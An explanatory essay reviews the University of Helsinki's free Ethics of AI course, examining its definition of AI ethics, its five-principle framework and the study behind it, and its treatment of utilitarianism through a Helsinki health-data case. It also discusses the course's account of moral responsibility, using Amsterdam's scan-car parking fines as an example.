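# How the University of Helsinki's Ethics of AI course teaches moral theory and accountability

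## What is the course, and how does it define AI ethics?

Ethics of AI is a free online course from the University of Helsinki on the moral questions that artificial intelligence raises. It opened on 27 November 2020 and is open to anyone. Companies, ministries and professional bodies had published many sets of ethical principles for AI since 2016. Many of these documents used the same few terms, such as transparency, fairness and responsibility, often without defining them. The course has a chapter on each of the main terms, with some of the philosophy behind it.

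Anna-Mari Rusanen, a philosopher who lectures in cognitive science at the university, is in charge of the course's content. In *Understanding the ethics of AI is a necessary civic skill*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), she describes how the course began. Students had suddenly begun crowding into her elective on the philosophy of AI, and civil servants were asking her the same questions, but there was no current teaching material that covered them. Teemu Roos and Patrik Floréen of FCAI raised the idea of an online course with her in late winter 2019. The computer scientists Jukka K. Nurminen and Sasu Tarkoma, the doctoral researcher Santeri Räisänen and the illustrator Saara Halmetoja worked on it with her.

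The partners are the cities of Helsinki, Amsterdam and London and Finland's Ministry of Finance, where Rusanen also works as a senior specialist on AI. They supplied real cases, and one of Helsinki's appears in the University of Helsinki's launch announcement, *The Ethics of AI online course urges us to consider what technology*. Pasi Rautio, a project manager for the city, imagines an algorithm that uses residents' health data to identify people with a raised risk of conditions such as cardiovascular disease. The city could then invite them for check-ups, which would improve their lives and cut costs. Rautio asks whether this would be ethical but doesn't answer.

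The course consists of text and assignments, with no videos, so learners can take it on a phone with a slow connection. They don't need to code, though the university recommends some familiarity with machine learning. To pass, learners must attempt 90% of the assignments, have 80% accepted and complete a final assignment, according to the University of Helsinki's *How to study*. The course is worth two European study credits. Finnish and Swedish versions followed on 23 November 2021, according to the university's *Massive open online course Ethics of AI translated in Finnish and Swedish*.

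FCAI counted more than 2,000 active students in 2021 and more than 60,000 people who had browsed the material. Those figures measure reach, and the only evidence of learning is feedback that Rusanen, who runs the course, relays in the same article. People who finished the course told her they hadn't realised that technical solutions involve questions of human rights. That is encouraging, but it is secondhand and comes from people who chose to write in.

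The University of Helsinki's course home page, *Welcome to the Ethics of AI!*, lists seven chapters: Introduction, Non-maleficence, Accountability, Transparency, Human rights, Fairness, and AI ethics in practice. The introduction gives the definitions that the other chapters depend on.

### The definition

The opening page of Chapter 1, the University of Helsinki's *A guide to AI ethics*, covers hopes that AI can help with climate change, poverty and disease, as well as harms already visible, such as discrimination and manipulation. It then asks how we should develop and use AI acceptably and sustainably, and what principles we should adopt.

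The next page, the University of Helsinki's *What is AI ethics?*, gives a much narrower formal definition. It describes AI ethics as a subfield of applied ethics concerned with how developers, manufacturers, authorities and operators should behave to minimise the ethical risks that AI can bring to society through its design, inappropriate application or deliberate misuse.

Rusanen and her colleagues sort these concerns into three time frames. The immediate concerns are security, privacy and transparency in existing systems. The medium-term concerns are the effects of using AI in the military, medical care, justice and education. The longer-term concerns are about the "fundamental ethical goals" of developing AI and bringing it into society.

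*The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Parliament published eight months earlier, defines AI ethics in nearly the same words as the course and with the same three-part scheme. The study refers to minimising harms where the course refers to risks, and it doesn't list authorities among the people with duties. Adding authorities makes sense for a course backed by three cities and a ministry.

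The larger change is in the last time frame. For Bird and colleagues, the longer-term concern is superintelligence, meaning AI systems that match or exceed human capabilities. The course's definition replaces this with the goals of AI development. That was probably an improvement in 2020 for an official deciding whether to buy a chatbot. But it also removed the scheme's only item about systems more capable than the people overseeing them, and that omission is harder to defend now than it was then.

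The course's time frames don't really sort questions by time, either. The course classes military and healthcare uses of AI as medium-term, but Bird and colleagues note that AI was already in military use and widespread in healthcare. Scope would be a better label, because some questions are about a single system, others are about an institution such as a hospital or a court, and the last group is about what a society wants the technology for.

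According to the same page of the course, AI ethics has become more general and "closer to engineering ethics", because one can analyse the ethics of a machine without assuming that the machine is an ethical agent. Machine ethics, by contrast, is the project of writing moral codes for machines to follow.

*Ethics of AI*, a lesson handout, covers this more fully, but it rewords the course text, so its phrasing may be the adapter's. The course's licence permits non-commercial adaptations, according to the University of Helsinki's *Responsible Teacher*. According to the handout, AI ethics for a long time dealt mainly with artificial moral agents, meaning machines that might one day make ethically significant decisions and so perhaps count as moral agents. Animals typically don't count as moral agents; nobody judges a squirrel's behaviour as right or wrong, for example. The standard illustration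 of this early focus is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics from 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

Asimov's laws are instructions for robots, while engineering ethics is about the duties of engineers. We can blame someone for a bad bridge without a theory of whether bridges have intentions. For Rautio's health algorithm, this shift means asking what the city may do with residents' records and setting aside whether the software could understand fairness. I would not call machine ethics the field's past, though.

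 The same page of the course lists the building of moral principles into autonomous machines among the things researchers still work on.

### Values, norms and Hume's rule

Calling AI ethics "applied" places it among the branches of ethics. The account here of those branches, and of the course's page on values and norms, relies on *Ethics of AI*, a learner's notes on chapter 1 published by Aniket Satbhai.

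Satbhai's notes list three branches of ethics. Meta-ethics examines what kind of thing ethical concepts refer to and how anyone could know about them. One meta-ethical question is whether "unfair" names a fact or expresses an attitude. The notes describe normative ethics as exploring practical means of determining ethical behaviour, though it is more usually defined as the study of what makes an action right or wrong. Applied ethics deals with what moral agents are obliged or permitted to do in particular situations or domains, such as whether a city may search health records to decide whom to invite for a check-up. That question is hard to answer without some view from normative ethics about what matters.

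The course defines values as the ideals and standards by which people evaluate things, choices and events. Some are intrinsic, such as happiness or freedom, and others are instrumental, such as money, which is worth having for what it gets you. Norms are principles and commands, based on values, about what people should do. They can be prescriptive ("be fair") or proscriptive ("do not discriminate").

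The notes distinguish moral norms from two looser uses of the word "norm". One is a statistical regularity, such as many computer scientists wearing black T-shirts. The other is a social norm, which is what a group believes to be appropriate among its members. A moral norm, such as a ban on using AI to manipulate behaviour, has an obligatory force beyond either. The distinction matters because people often say "everyone in the industry does it" to show that something is permissible, when it only describes a regularity.

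That mistake is an example of a more general one, which the course discusses under the name Hume's guillotine, after the philosopher David Hume (1711–76). Facts count in moral reasoning, but no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is unless the argument also includes a value statement.

The course uses biased data as its example. The fact that a data set is biased does not by itself imply that it should or shouldn't be biased. According to Satbhai's record of the example, the real problem is that biases may increase discrimination.

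This is right as far as it goes, but it stops a step short. Whether biased data increase discrimination is itself a factual question, and one could run the system and count. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The data set represents some group badly.
2. A system trained on it will treat members of that group worse.
3. It is wrong to treat people worse for that reason.
4. So the people responsible ought to correct the data or not use the system.

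Only the third line contains the value. It is easy to overlook because the word "discrimination" usually implies that the treatment is wrong. But an algorithm that invited more old people than young people to heart check-ups would also treat groups differently, and few would object, so someone has to say which differences in treatment are wrong and why.

### Five principles and the study behind them

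The last page of chapter 1, the University of Helsinki's *A framework for AI ethics*, moves from norms in general to the ones the course adopts. According to the page, AI ethics has "quite rapidly converged" on five principles: non-maleficence (do no harm), responsibility or accountability, transparency and explainability, justice and fairness, and respect for various human rights, such as privacy and security.

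The citation is to Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), a review in *Artificial Intelligence* by three researchers at ETH Zurich. They gathered 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for AI, grouped the ethical vocabulary under eleven headings, and counted how many documents featured each heading. In *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), Ienca and Vayena repeated the exercise on 116 documents for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation.

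| Principle | Documents in 2019 (of 84) | Documents in 2020 (of 116) | Place in the course's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 101 | Own principle |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 97 | Own principle |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 84 | Own principle |
| Responsibility | 60 | 79 | Own principle |
| Privacy | 47 | 74 | An example under human rights |
| Beneficence | 41 | 58 | Joined to non-maleficence |
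| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 48 | Not named |
| Trust | 28 | 41 | Not named |
| Sustainability | 14 | 20 | Not named |
| Dignity | 13 | 20 | Not named |
| Solidarity | 6 | 10 | Not named |

Five headings each cover more than half of the documents in both counts, so the course's claim rests on a real finding. The 2020 count is not independent support, since it drew on the earlier review and reused its headings. "Converged" is too strong, because no principle appeared in all 84 documents, and 37 of them had nothing under privacy. Jobin and colleagues also found that documents using the same word differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. On transparency, for instance, some recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing a system's limitations or the laws that apply to it.

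The principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues give a case relevant to the biased-data example: the usual remedy for bias is larger and more diverse data sets, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. The course page says that organisations' views "differ in some respects", but this understates a disagreement that starts as soon as anyone tries to apply the list.

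The course's fifth principle, human rights, departs furthest from the study and is not among its eleven headings. The study lists privacy instead, and puts security under non-maleficence, along with safety and protection. In the 2020 review, Ienca and Vayena checked separately for the broader principle of human rights. They found that 62 of the 116 documents explicitly called for promoting human rights or warned against violating them, while 74 covered privacy. The course therefore replaces a moderately supported principle with one that has rather less support, but still cites the study.

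There are decent reasons for the swap, since human rights legally bind public authorities and public officials are a large part of the intended audience. But the fifth principle overlaps with much of the fourth, because protection from discrimination is also a human right. One of the 84 documents, the Toronto Declaration, is about that right.

The page then restates the five principles as questions, and non-maleficence becomes "beneficence/non-maleficence", with the question of whether we should use AI for good and not for causing harm. Beneficence, the principle of doing good, appeared in one fewer than half of the documents in the 2019 count. Most of the questions, such as "Should AI be fair?", are ones nobody would answer no to. The exception is accountability, where the question is whom to blame.

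Hume's rule applies here as well. Most guidelines mention transparency, but it doesn't follow that AI ethics ought to be about transparency. That conclusion needs another premise, perhaps that broad agreement is good evidence of what matters. The premise is weaker than it looks for these documents, because the United States and the United Kingdom issued more than a third of them, and Jobin and colleagues found no African or South American country represented except through international bodies. In the University of Helsinki announcement, Rusanen says the practical implementation of such guidelines is often half-baked and brings up "ethics washing", the polishing of a public image on false grounds.

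### Is AI ethics about reducing risk?

Chapter 2 begins by separating the two principles that the second list had combined. Its first page, the University of Helsinki's *What should we do?*, says that beneficence encourages the creation of AI for the common good, while non-maleficence concerns AI's risks and negative consequences. It criticises AI ethics for focusing mostly on non-maleficence, with discussion centred on how developers, manufacturers, authorities and others should minimise ethical risks, often in terms of hacking, technical measures or risk management. As a result, it says, deep problems remain "oversimplified and unanswered".

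The approach under criticism is, almost word for word, chapter 1's definition of the field.

The complaint that AI ethics focuses too much on harm has some support. Jobin and colleagues found non-maleficence in about one and a half times as many documents as beneficence, and suggest that people's general tendency to give more weight to negative things may partly explain this. The ratio may exaggerate the focus on harm, since they counted ordinary words like "security" and "protection" as non-maleficence, and almost any such document would include them. The handout *Ethics of AI* gives a longer version of the criticism, in which the focus on harm turns ethics into a search for technical fixes and leaves out the control and governance of AI.

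If AI ethics is the study of how to minimise risk, as chapter 1 defines it, then the question of what AI is for falls outside the subject. Yet the course's own longer-term time frame is about that question. The definition could be defended as a report of what the field does, which chapter 2 then criticises, but it would still exclude the question.

The definition leaves out the harm of not using AI, as Rautio's health algorithm shows. The surest way for Helsinki to minimise the system's risks is never to build it, because then no records leak and no one receives a false alarm. But some residents will have heart attacks that a check-up might have prevented, and a sensible ethical assessment has to weigh those against the leaks and false alarms avoided. The heart attacks could also be called risks, but the definition covers risks that arise from AI, and these arise from doing without it. Jobin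 and colleagues found the same tension in the guidelines, between avoiding harm at all costs and balancing risks against benefits.

The list of people with duties is similarly narrow. It omits citizens, although Rusanen told FCAI that they should understand algorithms well enough to judge whether development is heading in a good or bad direction. By 2021, the University of Helsinki reported, she was writing that AI ethics had become a question of politics, money and power. The question on the opening page, about how we should develop and use the technology and by what principles, covers all of this and would have been a better definition.

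The meaning of doing good would still be an open question. Chapter 2 uses the meaning of the "common good" as its example of a neglected problem. The classical answer it offers is utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much their benefits outweigh their harms for everyone affected.

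## Which moral theories does the course teach, and how well?

Chapter 2 offers only "one classical philosophical answer" to what the common good is, and its second page, the University of Helsinki's *The common good*, is about utilitarianism. Utilitarianism counts everyone's well-being equally. It is a form of consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. The course briefly mentions two other forms. Egoists count only their own well-being, and prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

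The course introduces the theory with a fuller version of Rautio's health algorithm. The reader plays Helsinki's chief digital officer, who has to decide whether the city should move from "reactive" to "preventive" healthcare. Machine learning systems would combine records from different health services to find the residents to invite. The reader has to ask whether the city has any right to search private medical data for this purpose, how residents would consent, and what happens to those who refuse or can't answer.

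The course is too quick to conclude that a reader who says yes because the advantages outweigh the risks was probably using utilitarianism. Most moral theories allow people to weigh advantages, and an official who cared only about the city's budget would weigh them too. The course's sample answer even says the city should look for an "ethically and legally acceptable way" to use the methods. A utilitarian has no separate test of ethical acceptability, because weighing the advantages and risks already determines what is acceptable.

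### Working through the health case

The course's method is to list the actions you could take, estimate the benefits and harms of each, and choose the one with the greatest net benefit. The course gives no figures for the health case, so all the figures here are invented.

Suppose the city searches the records of 10,000 residents and prevents 100 illnesses, and preventing each illness is worth 50 units of well-being. The benefit is 5,000 units. If each resident loses 0.3 units of privacy, the harm is 3,000 units and the net result is +2,000, so the city should go ahead. If each loses 0.6 units, the harm is 6,000 and the net is −1,000, so the city should not.

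Both sums use the same software and the same number of illnesses averted. The answer changes because of a number that nobody knows how to measure, which is the course's first objection to utilitarianism. Chapter 1's distinction between facts and values applies here too. A hospital can count illnesses, but it can't work out from the count how many units an illness is worth compared with a stranger reading your medical history.

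Listing the options, the first step, matters as much as the arithmetic, because the method can only find the best option on the list. The city could also ask residents for permission first. Suppose 6,000 agree, and those who agree mind the search less, at 0.1 units each.

| Option (all figures invented) | Illnesses averted | Privacy loss per person searched | Net units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | None | 0 |
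| Search all 10,000, low privacy loss | 100 | 0.3 | +2,000 |
| Search all 10,000, high privacy loss | 100 | 0.6 | −1,000 |
| Ask first, those who agree have average risk | 60 | 0.1 | +2,400 |
| Ask first, those who agree have lower risk | 40 | 0.1 | +1,400 |

For a utilitarian, asking for consent first gives the best result if the people who agree are typical. But if the people most at risk are the least likely to answer a letter, and the privacy loss is low, searching everyone is better.

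### What the units measure

Utilitarians also disagree about what the units stand for. The course defines utility in terms of "well-being or happiness" without elaborating, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes three kinds of theory. For hedonists, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count, so a resident who never learns of the search, and is never affected by it, loses nothing. On a desire theory, she loses something if she wanted her records left alone, whether or not she finds out. On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whatever they feel or want, and control over one's own life could be one of them. The privacy loss could be zero on one theory and more than 0.5 on another, and the city couldn't find out which theory is right by surveying residents.

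The course takes its definition of utility from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, but it cuts the quotation just before the part needed for this chapter. Bentham answers the question about the common good in the fuller passage, which Introduction to Ethics' *Utilitarianism* reprints. He adds there that if the party in question is the community, utility means the community's happiness. He also applies the principle to "every measure of government", which would include a city's health programme.

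The course says that utilitarianism considers the interests of all humans equally, but Bentham counted animals too. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he argued that what matters is whether a creature can suffer. Counting animals would matter a great deal for an AI system that runs a chicken farm, though not for a search of medical records.

### Act and rule, total and average

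The course lists some disagreements among utilitarians but doesn't apply them to its case. Act utilitarians judge each action by its own likely results, as in the sums above. Rule utilitarians follow the rules they expect to bring the best results, so they would ask what happens if cities generally search medical records whenever the sum comes out positive. Some patients might stop telling their doctors about drinking or depression, and a sum for one programme in one city could easily leave out the illnesses that follow.

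Other utilitarians disagree about whether to maximise total or average well-being. These goals can conflict only when the number of people changes, because the average is the total divided by the population. The average view doesn't take into account how many individuals exist, according to the *Glossary* of an online textbook on utilitarianism. Suppose 100 people have 60 units each, and a policy leads to the birth of 10 more people with 40 units each. The total rises from 6,000 to 6,400, while the average falls from 60 to about 58. In the health case, roughly the same people exist whatever the city decides, so the official can ignore this dispute.

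The course's third option, maximising the minimum, doesn't belong on the list. It gives all the weight to whoever is worst off, so even a huge gain for everyone else counts for nothing. That contradicts the equal consideration of interests that the course attributed to utilitarianism two sentences earlier.

The course also presents the principle of diminishing marginal utility, that each extra unit of something adds less benefit than the one before. Its examples are exercise, where too much leads to overtraining, and candy, where too much leads to illness. In both examples the total benefit eventually falls, which the principle does not imply. If five weekly training sessions add 10, 6, 3, 1 and −2 units of benefit, each session adds less than the one before, but the total rises to 20 by the fourth session and falls, to 18, only at the fifth.

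The principle is more useful for deciding how to share things out. Helsinki would send its first thousand invitations to the residents at highest risk, where they would prevent the most illness. The next thousand would prevent less. At some point another invitation would do more harm by causing worry than good by preventing illness, and the city should stop there.

### The objections

The course says that benefits and harms are hard to measure in advance, and gives four reasons why they are also hard to compare. First, people's values, preferences and cultures affect what they count as a benefit. Second, benefits change with circumstances: a faster car is better for racing but not obviously better as a school bus. Third, real situations are too complex to foresee, as with military robots. Estimates differ on whether these robots reduce civilian casualties, an enemy can fool their image recognition,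 and governments might declare war more readily if robots take most of the physical risk. If robots halved the deaths in each war but doubled the number of wars, the total number of deaths would stay the same.

A utilitarian can accept all of this. The city still has to decide, and anyone who thinks consequences matter at all has to estimate them. The estimates needn't be exact. In the invented case, the break-even point is a loss of 0.5 units of privacy per resident, so the official only has to judge whether the real loss is above or below that. That amounts to asking whether averting one illness justifies searching 100 people's records without asking them. People can discuss this without agreeing on a unit of well-being.

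The course also presents the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, an objection to utilitarianism that would remain even if everyone could measure well-being perfectly. The monster gets more pleasure from any resource than anyone else would, so if we ought to maximise utility, we should apparently give it everything. The usual utilitarian reason for sharing is diminishing marginal utility, but Nozick's example assumes that this doesn't apply to the monster. Utilitarians can reply that no such creature exists, and that our reaction to the example is poor evidence because nobody can really imagine a life that contains more well-being than a whole city. This reply is fair for practical purposes, but it doesn't show that the theory would give the right answer if the monster existed.

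The course's fourth reason is the strongest objection, but it doesn't belong in a list of reasons why comparison is difficult. According to the course, even if a preventive health system benefits many people, we still have to ask whether privacy matters, whether the city may force knowledge of a risk on someone who would rather not know, and whether everyone has equal access. Equal access is a problem for utilitarianism more than for consequentialism in general. A utilitarian would count 5,000 units for averting 100 illnesses, whether in one rich district or across the city, but a prioritarian consequentialist could prefer whichever does more for the worst off.

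On privacy, utilitarians reply that a right is a rule worth keeping because of its results. If patients trust the city with their records, they tell their doctors more, and everyone is healthier. The city should therefore respect privacy even when a single search looks beneficial. This explains a lot, including why people accept exceptions in emergencies, but it gives the wrong reason for the right. Suppose one official searches one resident's file, finds nothing and never tells anyone. Most people would say that the official has wronged that resident. A rule utilitarian can say that the official broke a useful rule, but the rule is useful mostly because of its effect on other people.

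### Deontology and virtue ethics

The privacy objection comes from a different kind of theory, deontology, which holds that duties or rights require or forbid some actions, even when violating those duties or rights would bring better results. Its best-known form is Immanuel Kant's, which *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (Mougan and Brand, 2023) describes as emphasising duties and principles over consequences. Virtue ethics judges actions by what a person of good character would do. *The common good* does not name deontology or virtue ethics.

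Deontological ideas appear later in the course, without the label. According to the University of Helsinki's *What are human rights?*, human rights take priority over considerations such as economic wealth, and nobody should use an AI application that could clearly violate them. Another page, *What is fairness*, credits Kant with the idea that all human beings have the same dignity and so are entitled to equal treatment. These are two important parts of deontology, but neither page connects them with the objections in chapter 2.

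Because rights take priority, the city in the health case can't justify overriding privacy by the money it would save. It is harder to say whether preventing illness would justify it, because the University of Helsinki also says that the right to life will generally outweigh the right to privacy. It isn't clear whether a raised risk of heart disease is enough to invoke the right to life. If it is, this exception to privacy could cover most of preventive medicine.

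Kant's own test is whether the city treats residents merely as a means. To find out what predicts a heart attack, the system's developers need records from thousands of people, many of whom will get nothing in return. The city then uses a particular resident's records to score her risk, and she may get a check-up. The scoring feels more intrusive, but it is for her benefit, so the developers' use of the records comes closer to treating people merely as a means.

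A deontologist may also want the city to help people, because beneficence can be a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes it as an obligation to help others further their important interests, often by preventing harm. Kant thought that duties not to wrong people are stricter than duties to help, which leave some choice about when and how. On that view, the city should offer the programme and ask residents first.

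The course argues against asking for permission by comparing two cases. If someone passes out in the street, we call an ambulance without explicit permission, but privacy concerns may stop a city from contacting a resident whose data show a risk. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the person in the street can't answer and needs help now, while most residents with a raised risk could reply to a letter.

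Consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, though the University of Helsinki's *Examples of human rights* presents it as a general requirement. The regulation also has a separate provision for preventive medicine, so the city might be legally free to search the records without consent and still have to decide whether it ought to ask.

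Virtue ethics focuses on the official's character. The Stanford encyclopedia's article on beneficence distinguishes it from benevolence, the character trait of being disposed to help others. A benevolent official would care how it feels to open a letter warning of a possible heart attack, and would have someone rewrite it. An honest one would tell residents that the city also hopes to save money. This advice is useful and isn't found in the sums, but it doesn't help the official decide how many false alarms are too many.

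Aristotle, the main source of virtue ethics, also offers a rival answer to the chapter's question. A 2024 University of Oxford white paper on Aristotle and AI criticises approaches that aim to satisfy preferences or maximise wealth, because neither is an ultimate value. It finds approaches based only on human rights law incomplete because they leave out virtues and the common good. On this view, people can flourish only in communities, and citizens should take turns at ruling and being ruled. The common good is hard to express as a total because residents share in it and help decide what it is. Under this approach, Helsinki would ask residents what they think of the programme before estimating how much privacy they would lose.

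The chapter 7 page *Ethics as doing* is about what organisations achieve by publishing ethical guidelines, such as reassuring investors or fending off regulation, though its title suggests virtue ethics. The next page, *Moving forward with ethics*, introduces another approach, the ethics of care, which concerns how people depend on one another and how actions affect the most vulnerable. The page ends with a motto about choice and destiny, credited to Aristotle.

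### Principles or rival theories?

Other introductions present the theories together. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics* covers consequentialist, deontological and virtue theories in one chapter, along with biocentric ethics, which extends moral concern to all living things. Slides for a University of Edinburgh course pair each theory with a question, which for virtue theories is who is doing the action. The AI Safety Book's *Normative Ethics* surveys the leading theories in an appendix.

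Nobody has settled which approach works best. *Teaching AI Ethics to Engineering Students* (Tuovinen and Rohunen, 2021), which draws on a pilot course at the University of Oulu in Finland, reported that many questions about what to teach in AI ethics, and how to teach it, were still open.

Helsinki has good reason to organise its course around principles and cases, because people who disagree about theory can often agree that a city should ask before it searches medical records. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress together wrote the principles for medicine that became a model for AI guidelines, although one leaned towards rule utilitarianism and the other towards deontology. A civil servant who has one afternoon will probably learn more from the health case than from a summary of Kant. Teaching theories as a set of options also lets learners pick whichever one supports what they already wanted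 to do.

Principles are less helpful when they conflict. In *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, Petersen (2021) asks what decision-makers should do when values such as accuracy and privacy clash, which is the official's problem in the health case. Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven argue in their handbook chapter *Ethics of AI* that lists of values are a good starting point but often aren't enough, because ethical problems depend on context. The course's own *From principles to doing* cites research that found no evidence that a professional code of ethics for computing influenced ethical decisions. That finding counts against relying on codes, but it doesn't show that moral theories would change anyone's behaviour.

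Chapter 2 has the disadvantages of both approaches. It names and explains one theory, then objects that the theory leaves out "other moral aspects", without saying what kind of theory would include them. A learner could conclude that ethics consists of calculation and a few concerns about privacy. The course's opening page promises basic ethical concepts and "their theoretical background". Two more short answers to the health case, based on other theories, would have provided much of that background.

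The course mentions residents who can't give consent but doesn't discuss how to treat them, which would have made a good exercise. A woman with advanced dementia, for example, can't reply to the city's letter. A utilitarian would include her if the expected benefit is greater than the harm. A deontologist would want someone who can speak for her and would ask what she would have agreed to. A virtue ethicist would ask how a kind and sensible official would treat her, and might send a nurse. The chapter prepares learners to give the utilitarian answer but gives them little help in explaining why someone might reject it.

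## Whom does the course hold responsible when an AI system causes harm?

*Algorithms and accountability*, the first page of Chapter 3 of the Ethics of AI MOOC, describes how cities use algorithms to check parked cars. The systems are fast and consistent, but a scanner can malfunction and suggest a ticket on invalid grounds. The course asks who should take responsibility when that happens.

The course first rules out holding the algorithm responsible. People who call a wrong ticket "the algorithm's fault" don't mean it literally. An algorithm can cause a wrong ticket without being guilty of it, much as ice can cause a fall. The organisations that design and use the algorithm can be morally responsible through their governance structures. In Amsterdam, according to the course, a human inspector makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it.

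### Parking control in Amsterdam

The city's own description is more complicated. It appears in the Algorithm Register's *Tax enforcement*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms that Amsterdam last changed in July 2026. Scan cars monitor more than 190,000 parking spaces, and a fine comes about in these steps:

1. Cameras photograph the parked cars, and an algorithm reads the number plates.
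2. The National Parking Register, a database of permits and payments, shows whether each car may park there.
3. If it may not, an employee of the contractor P1 checks the plate reading and looks for an exception, such as a driver who is unloading or waiting at a traffic light.
4. If the employee is in doubt, an inspector goes to look at the car.
5. If there is no exception, the municipal tax authority traces the owner and issues the fine.

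The owner can then view the photographs online and has six weeks to object. The inspector the course refers to is usually a contractor's employee who looks at photographs, and a different body sends the fine.

Arno Lodder, a professor of internet law in Amsterdam, thought it unlikely that the city really checked every case by hand, according to Security Management's *Bekeuringen door scanauto mogelijk in strijd met privacywet*. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since surveyed nine unnamed municipalities. Its *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) reports that a human check always follows the scan, though mostly remotely.

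Inspectors judge dozens of images a minute, according to a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that the authority cites. Amsterdam uses four to six photographs of each car, according to *Digital unterstützte Parkraumkontrolle* (Aichinger, 2026), a guide for German cities. At 30 images a minute and five images per car, an inspector would spend ten seconds checking each car.

Amsterdam checked Dutch cars about 62 million times in 2025, and 1.2% of those checks led to a fine, or roughly 740,000 fines. The city upheld about 83,000 objections. *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026), a chart of the city's data by the German transport think tank Agora Verkehrswende, breaks down the upheld objections by cause.

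| Cause of the error | Share of upheld objections | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's own mistake, waived as goodwill | 81.1% | 67,000 |
| Scanning or interpreting the data | 8.4% | 7,000 |
| Parking-rights database or data transfer | 7.6% | 6,300 |
| Other | 2.9% | 2,400 |

Amsterdam cancelled about one fine in nine. The data protection authority found a similar share across the municipalities it surveyed. Because some people never object, it estimates that more than 10% of scan-car fines are wrong. Amsterdam's breakdown suggests that scanners cause only a small part of these errors. Most of the drivers had made a mistake themselves, for instance by typing the wrong plate into a parking machine. But the city classified the errors itself, and it has an interest in how they are classified.

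### What the course means by accountability

The next page, the Ethics of AI MOOC's *What is accountability?*, defines accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts, and also as an acknowledgement of responsibility. A later page, *The problem of individuating responsibilities*, describes it as an obligation to accept responsibility and disclose results. These definitions differ, because a city can be answerable for a wrong fine and refuse to acknowledge it. Other writers on AI ethics also use the term in widely varying ways, as Lechterman (2021) notes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*.

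The course then separates legal from moral responsibility. Someone is legally responsible for an event when a legal system can penalise them for it, and morally responsible for an act when others can blame them for it. Either can exist without the other. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains that Dutch law attributes a parking fine to the municipality even when a contractor imposes it, so the municipality is legally responsible before anyone knows who made the mistake. The course's legal definition is a little narrow, since a city that has to cancel a fine and return the money is legally responsible without being penalised. From this point, the course deals only with moral responsibility.

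It also distinguishes three senses of accountability, each of which points to a different kind of action. The page gives no examples, but the parking case has one for each:

- **Who is responsible for which effect.** Someone has to establish whether the inspector, the supplier or the city should answer for a misread plate.
- **A feature of the social system that develops, produces and uses AI.** Drivers can object, and cities can commission audits, though only one of the nine municipalities reported having had both an internal and an external one.
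- **A feature of the AI system itself.** The system keeps the photographs, so a driver can see what the camera saw.

A city could find the right person to blame for every error and still do badly in the second sense if drivers had no practical way to object. This is one reason to care about accountability even when a person makes the decision. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) also argues that accountability matters beyond fully automated decisions and opaque models.

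### Who is open to blame?

According to the Ethics of AI MOOC's *Who should be blamed*, only moral agents are morally responsible for what they do. A moral agent is someone who can act with reference to right and wrong. Responsibility requires both moral autonomy and the ability to evaluate the consequences of actions.

Moral autonomy is the capacity to impose the moral code on oneself, and the course divides it into three requirements. First, agents must be able to rule themselves without manipulation by others and to act without external or internal constraints. Second, the desires and values that move them must be authentic. Third, they need enough cognitive skill to predict and compare consequences and to judge their own motives. This third requirement partly repeats the second condition for responsibility.

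The idea of imposing the moral code on oneself comes from Kant, who called the will autonomous when it follows a law that its own reason gives it. For Kant, people who act merely on a desire are not autonomous, however authentic the desire. The requirement of authentic desires comes from a different tradition, concerned with whether a person's motives are really her own. An inspector who finds the photographs dull but checks them carefully because drivers deserve it is autonomous in Kant's sense. One who checks them because he loves catching mistakes acts on an authentic desire. Both are responsible for their work, so combining the two theories under one name does little harm here.

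The condition that people are responsible only if they act without constraints is a bigger problem. Taken literally, it would excuse almost anyone who has a boss. It works better as a matter of degree, so that an inspector whose manager threatens to fire him for cancelling fines is less to blame than one under ordinary supervision.

Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person's conduct must be causally connected to the outcome, they must know about the possible consequences and be able to consider them, and they must be free to choose. The course's version of the second condition is weaker because it mentions only the ability to evaluate consequences. An inspector could have that ability without having had any way to know that a particular ticket was wrong.

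### One wrong ticket

Suppose a dent in a number plate makes the camera read a 3 as an 8. If the inspector misses the error, the fine goes to someone whose car has never been on that street. The city's register entry lists this kind of misreading, by both camera and inspector, as the system's main risk.

The scanner caused the error, but it meets neither of the course's two conditions, because it has no moral code to impose on itself and can't consider how a fine affects someone. When engineers call such a system autonomous, they mean only that it can carry out a task without a person in control.

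The supplier's engineers are moral agents. If they tested the software on damaged plates and told the city how often it failed, it would be hard to blame them for this ticket. If they found the fault and kept quiet, they knowingly let drivers receive wrong fines. It is less clear whether the company itself can be blamed. The course says that organisations can be morally responsible, but it also says that only moral agents can be, and that moral agents need authentic desires to be autonomous. Some philosophers think that a group with settled procedures for making and carrying out decisions is itself an agent. Others think that blaming a company is shorthand for blaming people inside it. The course needs one of these views to make its two statements consistent.

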